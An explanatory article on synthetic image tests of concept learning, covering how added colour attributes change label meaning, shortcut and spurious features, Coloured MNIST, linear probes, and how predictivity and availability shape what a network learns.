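# Colour and other added attributes in synthetic image tests of concept learning

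## Synthetic image tests and what they are meant to show

A synthetic image test checks whether a neural network has learned a particular concept, such as a shape or a number. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels on the training examples. In a synthetic test, the researcher writes a program that draws the images, and so knows what each image contains and decides which properties occur together. Photographs don't give the researcher this control. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that had learned to detect grass, and so classified cows well except when the cow stood somewhere unusual, such as a beach.

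An attribute is any property of an image or object that the designer can set, such as colour, shape, size, position or number. Designers often add attributes beyond the one they care about, especially colour. Adding colour can preserve the meaning of the class labels, make it ambiguous or change it, depending on how colour enters the dataset.

The method comes from psychology. *A Study of Thinking* (Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, 1956) describes sorting things into classes as treating some properties as relevant and others as irrelevant. Its experiments used 81 cards (3⁴) that varied in four attributes with three values each: shape (square, cross or circle), colour (red, black or green), number of shapes (one to three) and number of borders (one to three). Lyle (1974), in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, reused the cards with student nurses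 and describes the procedure. The experimenter shows the learner one card that fits a hidden rule, such as "three green objects". The learner then picks further cards, hears after each pick only whether it fits, and tries to state the rule. The first card is compatible with 15 rules (2⁴ − 1), since each of its four values may or may not belong to the rule and at least one must. A learner who changes one attribute at a time needs about four picks. If a red card in place of a green one still fits, for example, colour is not part of the rule; otherwise it is. A learner who changes two attributes at once and hears "no" cannot tell which of them mattered. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin also used a version in which the experimenter fixed the series of cards in advance. Ordinary training of a network resembles this version, because the network cannot choose its examples.

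### How a designer builds the dataset

The running example is a small dataset of images, each showing one to four discs on a plain background and labelled with the number of discs. Building it takes four steps.

1. The designer chooses the attributes. Here they are the number of discs *n*, their colour *c*, their size *s* and their positions *p*.
2. The designer chooses a distribution *P*(*n*, *c*, *s*, *p*), which fixes how often each combination of values occurs. Each number might appear in a quarter of the images, with one of four colours picked at random whatever the number.
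3. A rendering program turns each draw from the distribution into an image.
4. A labelling rule, which is a function from attributes to class labels, gives each image its label. Here the function returns *n* and ignores everything else.

The intended concept is the attribute, or combination of attributes, that the test is meant to show the network has learned. In the disc images it is number, which is also what the labelling rule computes. The two are still distinct, because the labelling rule is part of the dataset and the intended concept is part of the designer's purpose.

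Number is also a meaningful attribute, because the labelling rule uses it and a change in number alone can change the correct label. Colour, in the version just described, is an irrelevant attribute: it varies independently of the label and of everything the labelling rule uses. Suppose now that all discs have the same size. Four discs then cover four times the area of one disc, and total coloured area predicts the label perfectly although nobody asked for it. Area has become a confounding attribute, one that lies outside the intended concept and yet predicts the label in the training data. (Much of the literature calls this a spurious feature.)

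Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021), in *KANDINSKYPatterns*, define the same recipe formally. A figure *k* is a square image of 1 to *n* non-overlapping objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. A statement *s*(*k*) is true or false of each figure, and a pattern is the set of all figures for which it is true. One of their statements requires two separate pairs of objects, with the same shape within each pair, the same colour within one pair and different colours within the other. They compare it with a narrower hypothesis, "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour". This hypothesis is true only of figures in the pattern, but it excludes many of them. If all the positive training images satisfied the hypothesis, it and the original statement would both fit every label in the training set.

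The distribution of images matters as much as the labelling rule, because it determines whether the images can distinguish that rule from a simpler one. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) uses 312 rules over the colours and shapes of ShapeWorld, a generator of pictures of simple abstract figures. One rule is "grey and not a circle". If the program draws its negative examples at random, there may be no grey circle among them, and then "grey" alone separates the positives from the negatives. The paper therefore fixes the mix of negatives for such rules: a third break only the colour condition, a third break only the shape condition (these are the grey circles), and a third break both.

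Researchers still use rules of this kind to compare people with networks. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses 108 concepts from an earlier study by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman. Of these, 34 are logical combinations of colour, shape and size, such as "blue or a circle".

### Test data from the same distribution and from a changed one

Machine learning researchers usually generate one pool of images, split it at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. Training and test images then come from the same distribution, so the test is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It detects a network that has only memorised its training images, because the test images are new, but it is much weaker evidence of which rule the network has learned.

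A short inequality shows why. Let *f* and *g* be two decision rules and let acc(*f*) and acc(*g*) be their accuracies on images from the distribution *P*. The two can differ by no more than the probability that *P* produces an image on which the rules disagree:

|acc(*f*) − acc(*g*)| ≤ Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)]

Suppose the designer makes every one-disc image red, every two-disc image green, every three-disc image blue and every four-disc image yellow. "Report the number" and "report the colour" then agree on every image that *P* can produce. The right-hand side is zero, both rules score 100%, and a larger test set from the same distribution cannot distinguish them.

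Colour can undermine a test of number even when it matches number only some of the time. An attribute's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. If colour matches number in 90 images out of 100, a network can score 90% using colour alone. The best score obtainable from colour alone is called the attribute-only baseline for colour, and a score of 88% on such a test is no evidence of counting. If colour is drawn independently of number and there are four equally common classes, the baseline for colour falls to 25%, the same as guessing.

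Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing on images that broke it. It had learned an unintended solution, using the position of the objects and making no effective use of their shape.

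A rule like this is called a shortcut because it works on the training data and on similar test data but differs from the intended rule. The images that exposed it form an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, in which the designer deliberately breaks a link that held in training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that location was only one alternative to shape. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would also have worked. The table shows the result of applying each rule when the designer changes one thing at a time.

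| Decision rule | Images like the training images | Location randomised, sizes as before | Size randomised, locations as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the object | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Shape of the object | works | works | works |

A network that counts white pixels would pass the test with randomised locations, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it recognises shapes. A changed-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts whose link to the label it breaks, and the designer has to think of those shortcuts beforehand. Failure is easier to interpret, because a network whose accuracy falls to chance when only location changes cannot have been relying on shape.

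Such tests can use held-out combinations or matched pairs. A held-out combination is a pairing of attribute values that appears in the test but not in training, such as three yellow discs when every yellow image in training had four. A matched pair is two images that differ only in one attribute and whatever necessarily changes with it, such as three red discs and three blue discs of the same size in the same places. Matched pairs follow the method of the careful player in the 1956 card task, except that the experimenter chooses what to compare. Colour is easy to change on its own, but number is harder because adding a disc also adds coloured area unless the discs shrink.

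Location and shape had perfect predictivity in the star-and-moon images, but the network used location. Its design helps explain why. The network was fully connected, meaning that each pixel position has its own weights, which makes location easy to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, is therefore too strong in concluding that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either rule, although it is right that both fit the training setup. Besides predictivity, attributes differ in availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use them, so the same images can test different things in different networks.

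### Three claims about what a network has learned

Good performance on a task and possession of the ability that the task was meant to measure can come apart in animals too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze apparently by the colours of its walls, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the colour discrimination disappeared. (The story reached one of them by personal communication in the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

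"The network has learned the concept of number" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- The network labels correctly. On images from some stated distribution, it outputs the right number.
- Its activations carry the concept. Activations are the values that the network computes on the way from image to output, and the claim is that someone who had only those values could recover the number of discs.
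- Its decisions depend on that information. If the information about number were different and all else stayed the same, the output would be different.

Accuracy supports the claim about correct labels, but only for the distribution the test images were drawn from. To test the claim about activations, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a network's internal activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe computes *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *g* turns the result into a prediction. Training on labelled examples sets *W* and *b* without changing the network.

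A high probe score means that the attribute is recoverable from that layer. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of such methods. Neither result establishes that the network's decisions depend on the attribute. Keeping the probe simple reduces the risk that the probe computes the attribute itself, but the later layers of the network may still not use what the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Belinkov, records an earlier, more optimistic view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may find features it does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between the presence of information and its causal use as well established. The same distinction applies to concept vectors, which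 are directions in a network's activations taken to stand for a concept.

The coloured discs show how some of the three claims can hold while others fail. A network trained on the version in which each number has its own colour labels new images from that distribution perfectly. A probe may well recover the number of discs from an early layer, since one disc and four discs produce different activations there whether or not later layers use the difference. The output may still depend on colour alone. To find out, the researcher shows the network a matched pair of images, one of three blue discs and one of the same discs in red. If the answer changes from "three" to "one", the decision depended on colour, which neither the accuracy nor the probe score would have revealed.

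## How an added attribute changes what a class label means

How an added colour affects the meaning of the disc images' class labels depends on whether the labelling rule uses colour and which combinations of number and colour occur. Suppose the designer has stopped size and position from predicting the label, leaving only number and colour. Four numbers and four colours make 16 combinations, and a labelling rule assigns a label to each. The images show the labels only for the combinations that occur, so every way of labelling the remaining combinations gives another rule that fits all the images.

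The attribute-only baselines come from the same table. Someone who sees only the colour *c* of an image does best by answering with the commonest label *y* for that colour, so the baseline for colour is

Σ_c *P*(*c*) · max_y *P*(*y* | *c*)

and the baseline for number has the same form.

### Labels that depend on number alone

If the program picks the colour at random, the label keeps its original meaning. All 16 combinations of number and colour occur, so "report the number" is the only rule that fits. That rule scores 100%, while a rule that uses only the colour scores 25%.

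If each number has its own colour (one disc red, two green, three blue, four yellow), only four of the 16 combinations of number and colour occur. Each of the other 12 could have any of four labels, so 4¹² = 16,777,216 rules fit the data. Nearly all of them are arbitrary, but "report the number" and "report the colour" are both simple, so the label could mean either number or colour.

Colour could instead match number in 90% of the images, with each of the other three colours equally common in the rest. All 16 combinations then occur again, but each mismatched one makes up only one image in 120. "Report the number" is again the only rule that fits every label, although a rule based on colour alone gets 90% of them right.

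Small details of the program and the sample matter. A program that keeps the matching colour 90% of the time and otherwise redraws from all four colours produces a match in 92.5% of images, because a quarter of the redraws match by chance. In a training set of 60 images, only about six would be mismatched, so at least half of the 12 mismatched combinations would be absent. Many rules would then fit the training set, even though only one fits the distribution the images were drawn from.

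### Labels that depend on number and colour

A labelling rule can also use colour, so that an image is positive only if it shows three red discs. The positive label then means "three and red" rather than just "three". If all 16 combinations were equally common, a network that always answered "negative" would score 94%, so the designer makes half the images positive. The accuracy a network can reach using only one attribute then depends on which negatives the designer includes.

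Suppose the negatives are spread evenly over the other 15 combinations, so that each combination makes up 1/30 of all images. A network that labels every image of three discs positive is right on all the positives (50% of images) and on the negatives with one, two or four discs (12/30, or 40%). It mislabels only the images of three discs in another colour (3/30, or 10%), so it scores 90% without using colour. By the same arithmetic, a network that labels every red image positive scores 90% without counting.

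Harder negatives lower the score that either attribute alone can reach. If half of the negatives show three discs that are not red, and half show red discs but not three of them, that score is 75%. But the label becomes ambiguous, because the data no longer include the nine combinations that are neither three nor red. A rule can accept or reject each of these, so 2⁹ = 512 rules fit the data. One is "three and red". Another is "three if and only if red", which also accepts two blue discs. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* avoids this ambiguity because a third of its negatives break both conditions. With that mix, either attribute alone would score 83% on the disc images.

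The last version uses only red and green discs, and the two colours are equally common at every number of discs. An image is positive if the number is odd or the discs are red, but not both (an "exclusive or"). One green disc is positive, one red disc is negative and two red discs are positive. Half the red images are positive, and the same is true of green images, odd numbers and even numbers. A classifier that uses only number or only colour therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing, while one that uses both can score 100%.

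### How much colour adds once number is known

Researchers use information theory to determine whether a network that already has the number would gain anything from colour, which a baseline doesn't show. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures uncertainty about the label *Y* in bits. It is 2 bits for four equally common labels and 1 bit when positive and negative labels are equally common. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*) is how much knowing the colour *C* reduces this uncertainty. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C* | *N*) is how much knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty that remains once the number *N* is known.

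When colour matches number in 90% of images, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the colour is

*H*(*Y* | *C*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (1/30) ≈ 0.63 bits

Colour therefore carries about 1.37 of the label's 2 bits. It adds nothing once the number is known, because the number determines the label. Under the exclusive-or rule, colour alone carries 0 bits, but nobody can label the images correctly without it.

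| Role of colour | Rules that fit | Number alone scores | Colour alone scores | Bits in colour alone | Bits colour adds to number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Always matches number | 16,777,216 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Matches number in 90% of images | 1 | 100% | 90% | 1.37 | 0 |
| "Three and red", negatives spread evenly | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| "Three and red", negatives that break one condition | 512 | 75% | 75% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
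| Exclusive or | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) splits the information that two attributes, *A* and *B*, hold about a label into four parts. One part is unique to *A*, one is unique to *B*, one is redundant because either attribute supplies it, and one is synergistic because it requires both. In the paper's example, the label consists of three fair coin flips, and a fourth flip serves as a key. *A* contains the first flip, the second flip, and whether the third flip differs from the key. *B* contains the second flip and the key. The first flip is therefore one bit unique to *A*, the second is one redundant bit, and the third is one synergistic bit.

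The part unique to *A* is defined as the smallest value of *I*(*Y*; *A* | *B*) over all joint distributions that preserve the distributions of (*Y*, *A*) and (*Y*, *B*). The other parts follow by subtraction. In the disc images, both bits are unique to number when colours are random and redundant when colour always matches number. At a 90% match, 1.37 bits are redundant and 0.63 are unique to number. Under the exclusive-or rule, the single bit is synergistic.

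Halder and colleagues propose measuring how spurious a dataset is by the information unique to the spurious attribute. For the disc images, this measure is zero whether colour matches number in 90% of images or in all of them, because colour has no unique information in either version. Yet a network could score 90% or 100%, respectively, without counting. On Waterbirds, a photographic dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, they found that the background's unique information far exceeded any information in the bird. But their estimate first compresses each image to a cluster number, which presumably loses much of what distinguishes the birds. The measure also requires someone to specify beforehand which attributes are spurious.

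### Coloured MNIST

The best-known dataset with an added colour doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Coloured MNIST from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, to demonstrate a training method of the same name that looks for rules which hold equally well across several training sets. The program generates each example in a fixed order:

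1. It takes a digit and assigns a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. It flips the preliminary label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. It copies the final label into a colour code and flips the code with a probability that depends on the set of images: 20% in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.
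4. It paints the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

These probabilities limit the accuracy of any rule that uses one attribute. A network that recognised every digit would still fail to match a quarter of the final labels, so a rule based on shape alone cannot score above 75% on any of the sets. The rule "red means 1, green means 0" scores higher than that in training but far lower in the test.

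| Rule | Training set with 20% colour flips | Training set with 10% colour flips | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| "Red means 1, green means 0" | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, to minimise error on both training sets together. These networks scored 87.4% in training but 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so they were mostly following colour. Colour alone allows 85% in training if the two sets are equally large, and adding shape cannot raise that limit, so the networks had probably also memorised some of their training images. Networks given greyscale versions of the same images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the most that shape alone allows. The networks could therefore learn the digits, and the ordinary ones failed because colour was available.

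Colour is such a useful predictor here because the colour code copies the label after the 25% noise has been added. It therefore carries information about the flips that the digit's shape cannot provide. If the program had copied the preliminary label instead, colour would agree with the final label in only 65% and 70% of the images in the two training sets (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 for the second set). Shape would then be the better predictor, and colour would add nothing to it, just as in the disc images with a 90% match. In the actual dataset, with both training sets pooled in equal parts, shape carries 0.19 bits of information about the label and colour adds another 0.30.

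Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the dataset to three variables, each with the value +1 or −1: a label *Y*, a shape *X*₁ that disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and a colour *X*₂. They calculate the predictor with the lowest squared error in training. When shape and colour agree, it predicts their shared value with a strength of 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they disagree, it predicts the colour's value with a strength of 0.31. Because its prediction always matches the colour, it is wrong 90% of the time once the colours flip in the test.

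They also work out a version in which shape is the stronger attribute. Label noise falls to 10%, and colour disagrees with the label in 20% and 25% of the training images. The best predictor always chooses the label that shape indicates, with a strength of 0.94 when colour agrees and 0.45 when it doesn't. Reversing the colours in the test leaves its accuracy at 90% but raises its squared error from about 0.15 to 0.28, whereas the error of a predictor that used only shape would stay at 0.18. A designer who recorded only accuracy would therefore miss colour's effect on the predictor's confidence.

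"Coloured MNIST" names more than one design. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) uses only the digits 1 and 5, on reddish and greenish backgrounds, with shape as the strong predictor and colour as the weak one. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.9% on images like those in training and 59.1% on images with random background colours, so it failed to use the better of the two attributes. In the 2019 dataset from Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is the attribute that predicts the training labels best, and the training data alone give no reason to call a network wrong for following it. Arjovsky and colleagues can call the link between colour and label spurious only because they know that it will reverse.

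### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable influences both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon's phase, which affects both the tides and the brightness of the night sky. The two are therefore correlated, although changing the tide would not brighten the sky. This correlation is still stable and useful for predicting tides.

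Machine learning researchers mostly use other criteria. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, 12 used the causal definition. The other criteria were whether a correlation carries over to new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether using it does harm (80) and whether a person would use it (53). A paper could count under more than one criterion. Harm has no obvious application to coloured discs, but the remaining criteria do apply and lead to different conclusions.

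The designer of synthetic images can apply the causal criterion by reading the program that generates them, but the dataset alone is not enough. If the labelling rule returns *n*, colour is non-causal however well it predicts the label. Under "three and red" or the exclusive-or rule, colour is causal, even where it carries 0 bits on its own. In Coloured MNIST, the label is set before the colour, so repainting a digit would not change its label. Kamath and colleagues' skeleton version draws the label first and derives both the shape and the colour from it. They point out in a footnote that the data are the same whether the program starts from the image or the label. However, when it starts from the label, shape is also an effect of the label, and changing the shape would not change the label. By the causal criterion, both attributes are then spurious, whereas only colour is spurious when the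 program starts from the image, even though the images and labels have the same distribution in both cases.

The word "confounder" is confusing for the same reason. In causal analysis it refers to the common cause, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains. If a program chooses the number of discs and then picks both the colour and the label to match, number is the confounder in this sense, although colour is still the confounding attribute.

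Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses the word for correlations that tend to change when the distribution of real-world data shifts. One advantage of this criterion is that the data can contain evidence about which correlations are stable. In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape agrees for 75% in both. The common practice of pooling and shuffling all the images destroys this evidence, because the two sets can no longer be compared.

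Even separate training sets may not show which attribute is stable. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous series of datasets in which shape at first disagrees with the label exactly 10% of the time, while colour's rate of disagreement ranges from 0 to 30%. Later in the series, colour's rate stays at 30% and shape's climbs towards 100%. Someone who trained on the whole early part of the series, which contains infinitely many datasets, would conclude that shape is the stable attribute and be wrong about all the later datasets. Bell and Wang similarly object that papers using stability as a criterion rarely state which new distributions they have in mind, and that every correlation fails under some possible distribution.

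In the exclusive-or images, colour taken by itself can look like a spurious attribute even though the labelling rule depends on it. Suppose that odd numbers make up 75% of one training set and 25% of another. Green discs are then positive 75% of the time in the first set and 25% of the time in the second. The link between colour and label reverses, and only the combination of colour and number has a stable link to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues allow for this, since they require stability of whatever the network extracts from the image, which may be a combination of attributes, rather than of each attribute separately.

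In synthetic tests, the best criterion for whether an attribute is spurious is the designer's intention. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts a correlation with the label as spurious if the attribute isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its example is again the waterbirds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but if the task is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Kamath and colleagues made the same point about colour by reversing the roles in Coloured MNIST, so that colour had a constant link to the label and the digit's link varied. In the skeleton version, this is the same problem with the names of the two attributes exchanged.

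The criterion of intention applies to every version of the disc images, including cases where the designer has made a mistake. If the designer meant to test "three" but wrote a program that labels only three red discs as positive, colour is meaningful but lies outside the intended concept. A network that counted perfectly and ignored colour would lose 10% on the evenly spread negatives, and the fault would be in the labels. Its weakness is that nobody can check the intention against the data, so the designer has to state it, preferably before seeing the results.

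Some researchers appeal to human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues note that people would typically sort the stars and moons by shape, but add that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that in medicine one may want a system to do better than people. Bell and Wang object that the criterion assumes all people see in the same way, whereas psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. The criterion also gives odd results in the synthetic cases. A person who saw only the training images and labels of Coloured MNIST would find that a quarter of the labels contradict the digits and about 15% contradict the colours, and might reasonably conclude that the labels refer to colour.

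All these criteria concern the dataset or the people who use it. Whether a correlation does any damage depends on the network as well. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, point out that mutual information measures only how strongly an attribute goes with the label, and ignores how hard the attribute and the intended concept are for a given model to learn. A network that receives greyscale images cannot exploit colour in Coloured MNIST, although the correlation is still in the data. They propose a statistic that depends on the model:

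*K* = log [ *P*(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / *P*(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

A group is a set of images with the same label and the same value of the suspect attribute, and the worst group is the one on which the network does worst. The reweighted model uses the same network but gives more weight in training to images from small groups, which penalises reliance on the correlation. A high *K* means that the correlation was making the task harder for that network. When Bell and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with solid grey, *K* fell. Someone still has to choose the suspect attribute before calculating *K*.

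### When number and colour always agree

When each number has its own colour, none of the criteria can determine from the data whether a label means the number or the colour. Swapping the two attributes, so that "one" trades places with "red" and so on, leaves the list of combinations and labels unchanged. Any quantity calculated from that list, such as accuracy, mutual information or unique information, therefore has the same value for both attributes.

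Applying the causal criterion would require the labelling program, because a program that looked up the colour in a list and returned its position would have produced the same dataset. Testing stability would require images in which the link with colour breaks, and there are none. The designer's intention would determine what the label means, but the network has no access to it. The network can't use the class name either, since an ordinary image classifier receives "three" as an arbitrary index that could equally well stand for "blue".

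A single pixel inside a disc is enough to determine the colour, while the number depends on the whole image. This may make one rule easier to learn than the other, but it doesn't affect which rule is correct. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say of the stars and moons that a network cannot infer from the training data which solution was intended.

A labelled image of three yellow discs would decide between the two simple rules, because its label would be "three" by number and "four" by colour. Even with that image, 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) rules would fit the training data, including one that counts yellow discs but labels all other discs by colour. Without it, a network that labels three yellow discs "four" is consistent with its training data.

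## Why a network learns one attribute rather than another

When number and colour always agree in the training images, a network may learn either one, depending on its design and training. Networks tend to learn the attribute they can extract more easily, sometimes even when another attribute predicts the label better.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In a photograph, a background may influence a network because it predicts the label well or because it fills most of the picture. To separate these explanations, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data from two hidden values. One, *z*₁, is the potential shortcut, and the other, *z*₂, is the intended attribute (they call it the "core" feature). Their program makes each example in five steps:

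1. It picks a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 equally often.
2. It draws *z*₁ and *z*₂ from normal distributions with means *y*μ₁ and *y*μ₂ and a variance of 1. Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments.
3. It turns each value into a list of 100 numbers, *e*ᵢ = αᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is a random direction of length 1 and αᵢ is the attribute's amplification.
4. It can pass either list through a fixed random network. The number of layers in that network is the attribute's nesting.
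5. It adds the two lists together. The network receives only this sum and the label.

The predictivity ρᵢ is the probability that the sign of *z*ᵢ matches the label. The designer chooses it by setting the mean:

μᵢ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρᵢ − 1)

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a mean of about 1.28, because a value with that mean and a variance of 1 falls below zero 10% of the time. A predictivity of 0.85 needs a mean of about 1.04.

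Amplification and nesting control an attribute's availability. An amplified attribute is like a large or repeated object in an image, and a nested one takes more computation to recover. Neither destroys information, since a classifier with access to the program could reverse both. They would therefore not affect an ideal classifier, so any effect they have comes from the network.

Accuracy says little about which attribute a network uses on data like these. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the intended attribute, the best possible classifier is right 90.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the shortcut loses less than six points. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested each trained network on 900 examples from a 30-by-30 grid, which crosses the values of the two attributes evenly. With the network's answers *ŷ* coded as 0 or 1 and *n* examples, they defined

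reliance = (2/*n*) · ( |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*z*₁)| − |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*z*₂)| )

Reliance is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the intended attribute, and 0 for one that follows both equally. Some use of the shortcut is statistically justified, so they subtracted the reliance of the best classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

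In the example with predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that follows both attributes equally therefore has a shortcut bias of about 0.67.

### When availability overrides predictivity

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units. When both attributes had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that attribute even when it was the worse predictor. These results are averages over 10 training runs. Averaged over three runs, networks also favoured an attribute with little nesting over a deeply nested one.

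The bias also depended on the network's design. When Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the intended attribute, with a predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew as they added layers. It was larger with nonlinear units than with linear ones, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce the bias.

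In images, a much smaller difference than an amplification of 64 was enough. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in random places and used each attribute to set the colour of one shape. The square, whose colour was the intended attribute, covered 400 pixels of an image of about 50,000. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, from random weights. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even when the circle's colour predicted the label less well than the square's. Both attributes were colours, so the result can't come from colour being easier to learn than another kind of attribute.

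They found a similar effect in the Waterbirds photographs. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. The network's accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Turning the background grey leaves most of its shapes in place, so colour was part of what made it available.

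### What the kernel argument proves

Hermann and colleagues also tried to derive the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. This approximates the training of a very wide network by a simpler method, in which the prediction for a new input depends on its similarity to the training examples. A fixed function *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures the similarity of two inputs.

The proof rescales one attribute slightly and compares the prediction function before and after. An attribute's sensitivity is a derivative of the agreement between the two functions with respect to the scale of that attribute. In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two attributes are equal in size for derivatives of every order. In a ReLU network they are equal up to the eighth derivative, and at the ninth the difference between them has the same sign as

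α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever attribute has the larger product of amplification and mean. When two attributes are equally predictive, it is always more sensitive to the more amplified one. It becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to an intended attribute with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times as large (1.28/1.04, calculated from unrounded values).

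The paper concludes that some shortcut bias is inevitable in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but its proof assumes a very wide hidden layer and small variances, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Small variances would make both attributes almost perfect predictors, unlike those in the experiments. The proof also keeps the similarity function fixed, so it doesn't cover networks that change their internal features during training. Because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative, the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. The experiments are better evidence that the bias is large enough to matter.

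### Colour when every attribute predicts the label

Whether colour is more available than shape or number has to be tested, and measuring availability only by what a network ends up using would be circular. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this by fitting linear probes to two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Colour was easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. The probe recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet.

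They then trained networks on images in which two attributes both predicted the label perfectly. After training with colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly recoverable and shape much less so. In two layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to recover than before training. After training with shape and texture, shape was easier to recover. In both pairs, the attribute that was easier to recover from the untrained networks was also easier to recover after training.

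Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether an easy attribute could displace a better predictor. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half held an easy attribute, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half held a hard one, which required an exclusive-or. The hard attribute always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy attribute's predictivity ranged from 0.5 to 1. In some cases the easy attribute suppressed the hard one despite being less predictive of the label.

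Learning a shortcut may therefore involve forgetting the intended attribute as well as encoding a spurious one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures these two processes separately in vision networks. Earlier blocks of layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious attribute, and later blocks mostly to forgetting the intended one. Both processes are spread across layers, and the paper concludes that remedies that freeze particular layers or slow their learning have to suit the dataset and the network.

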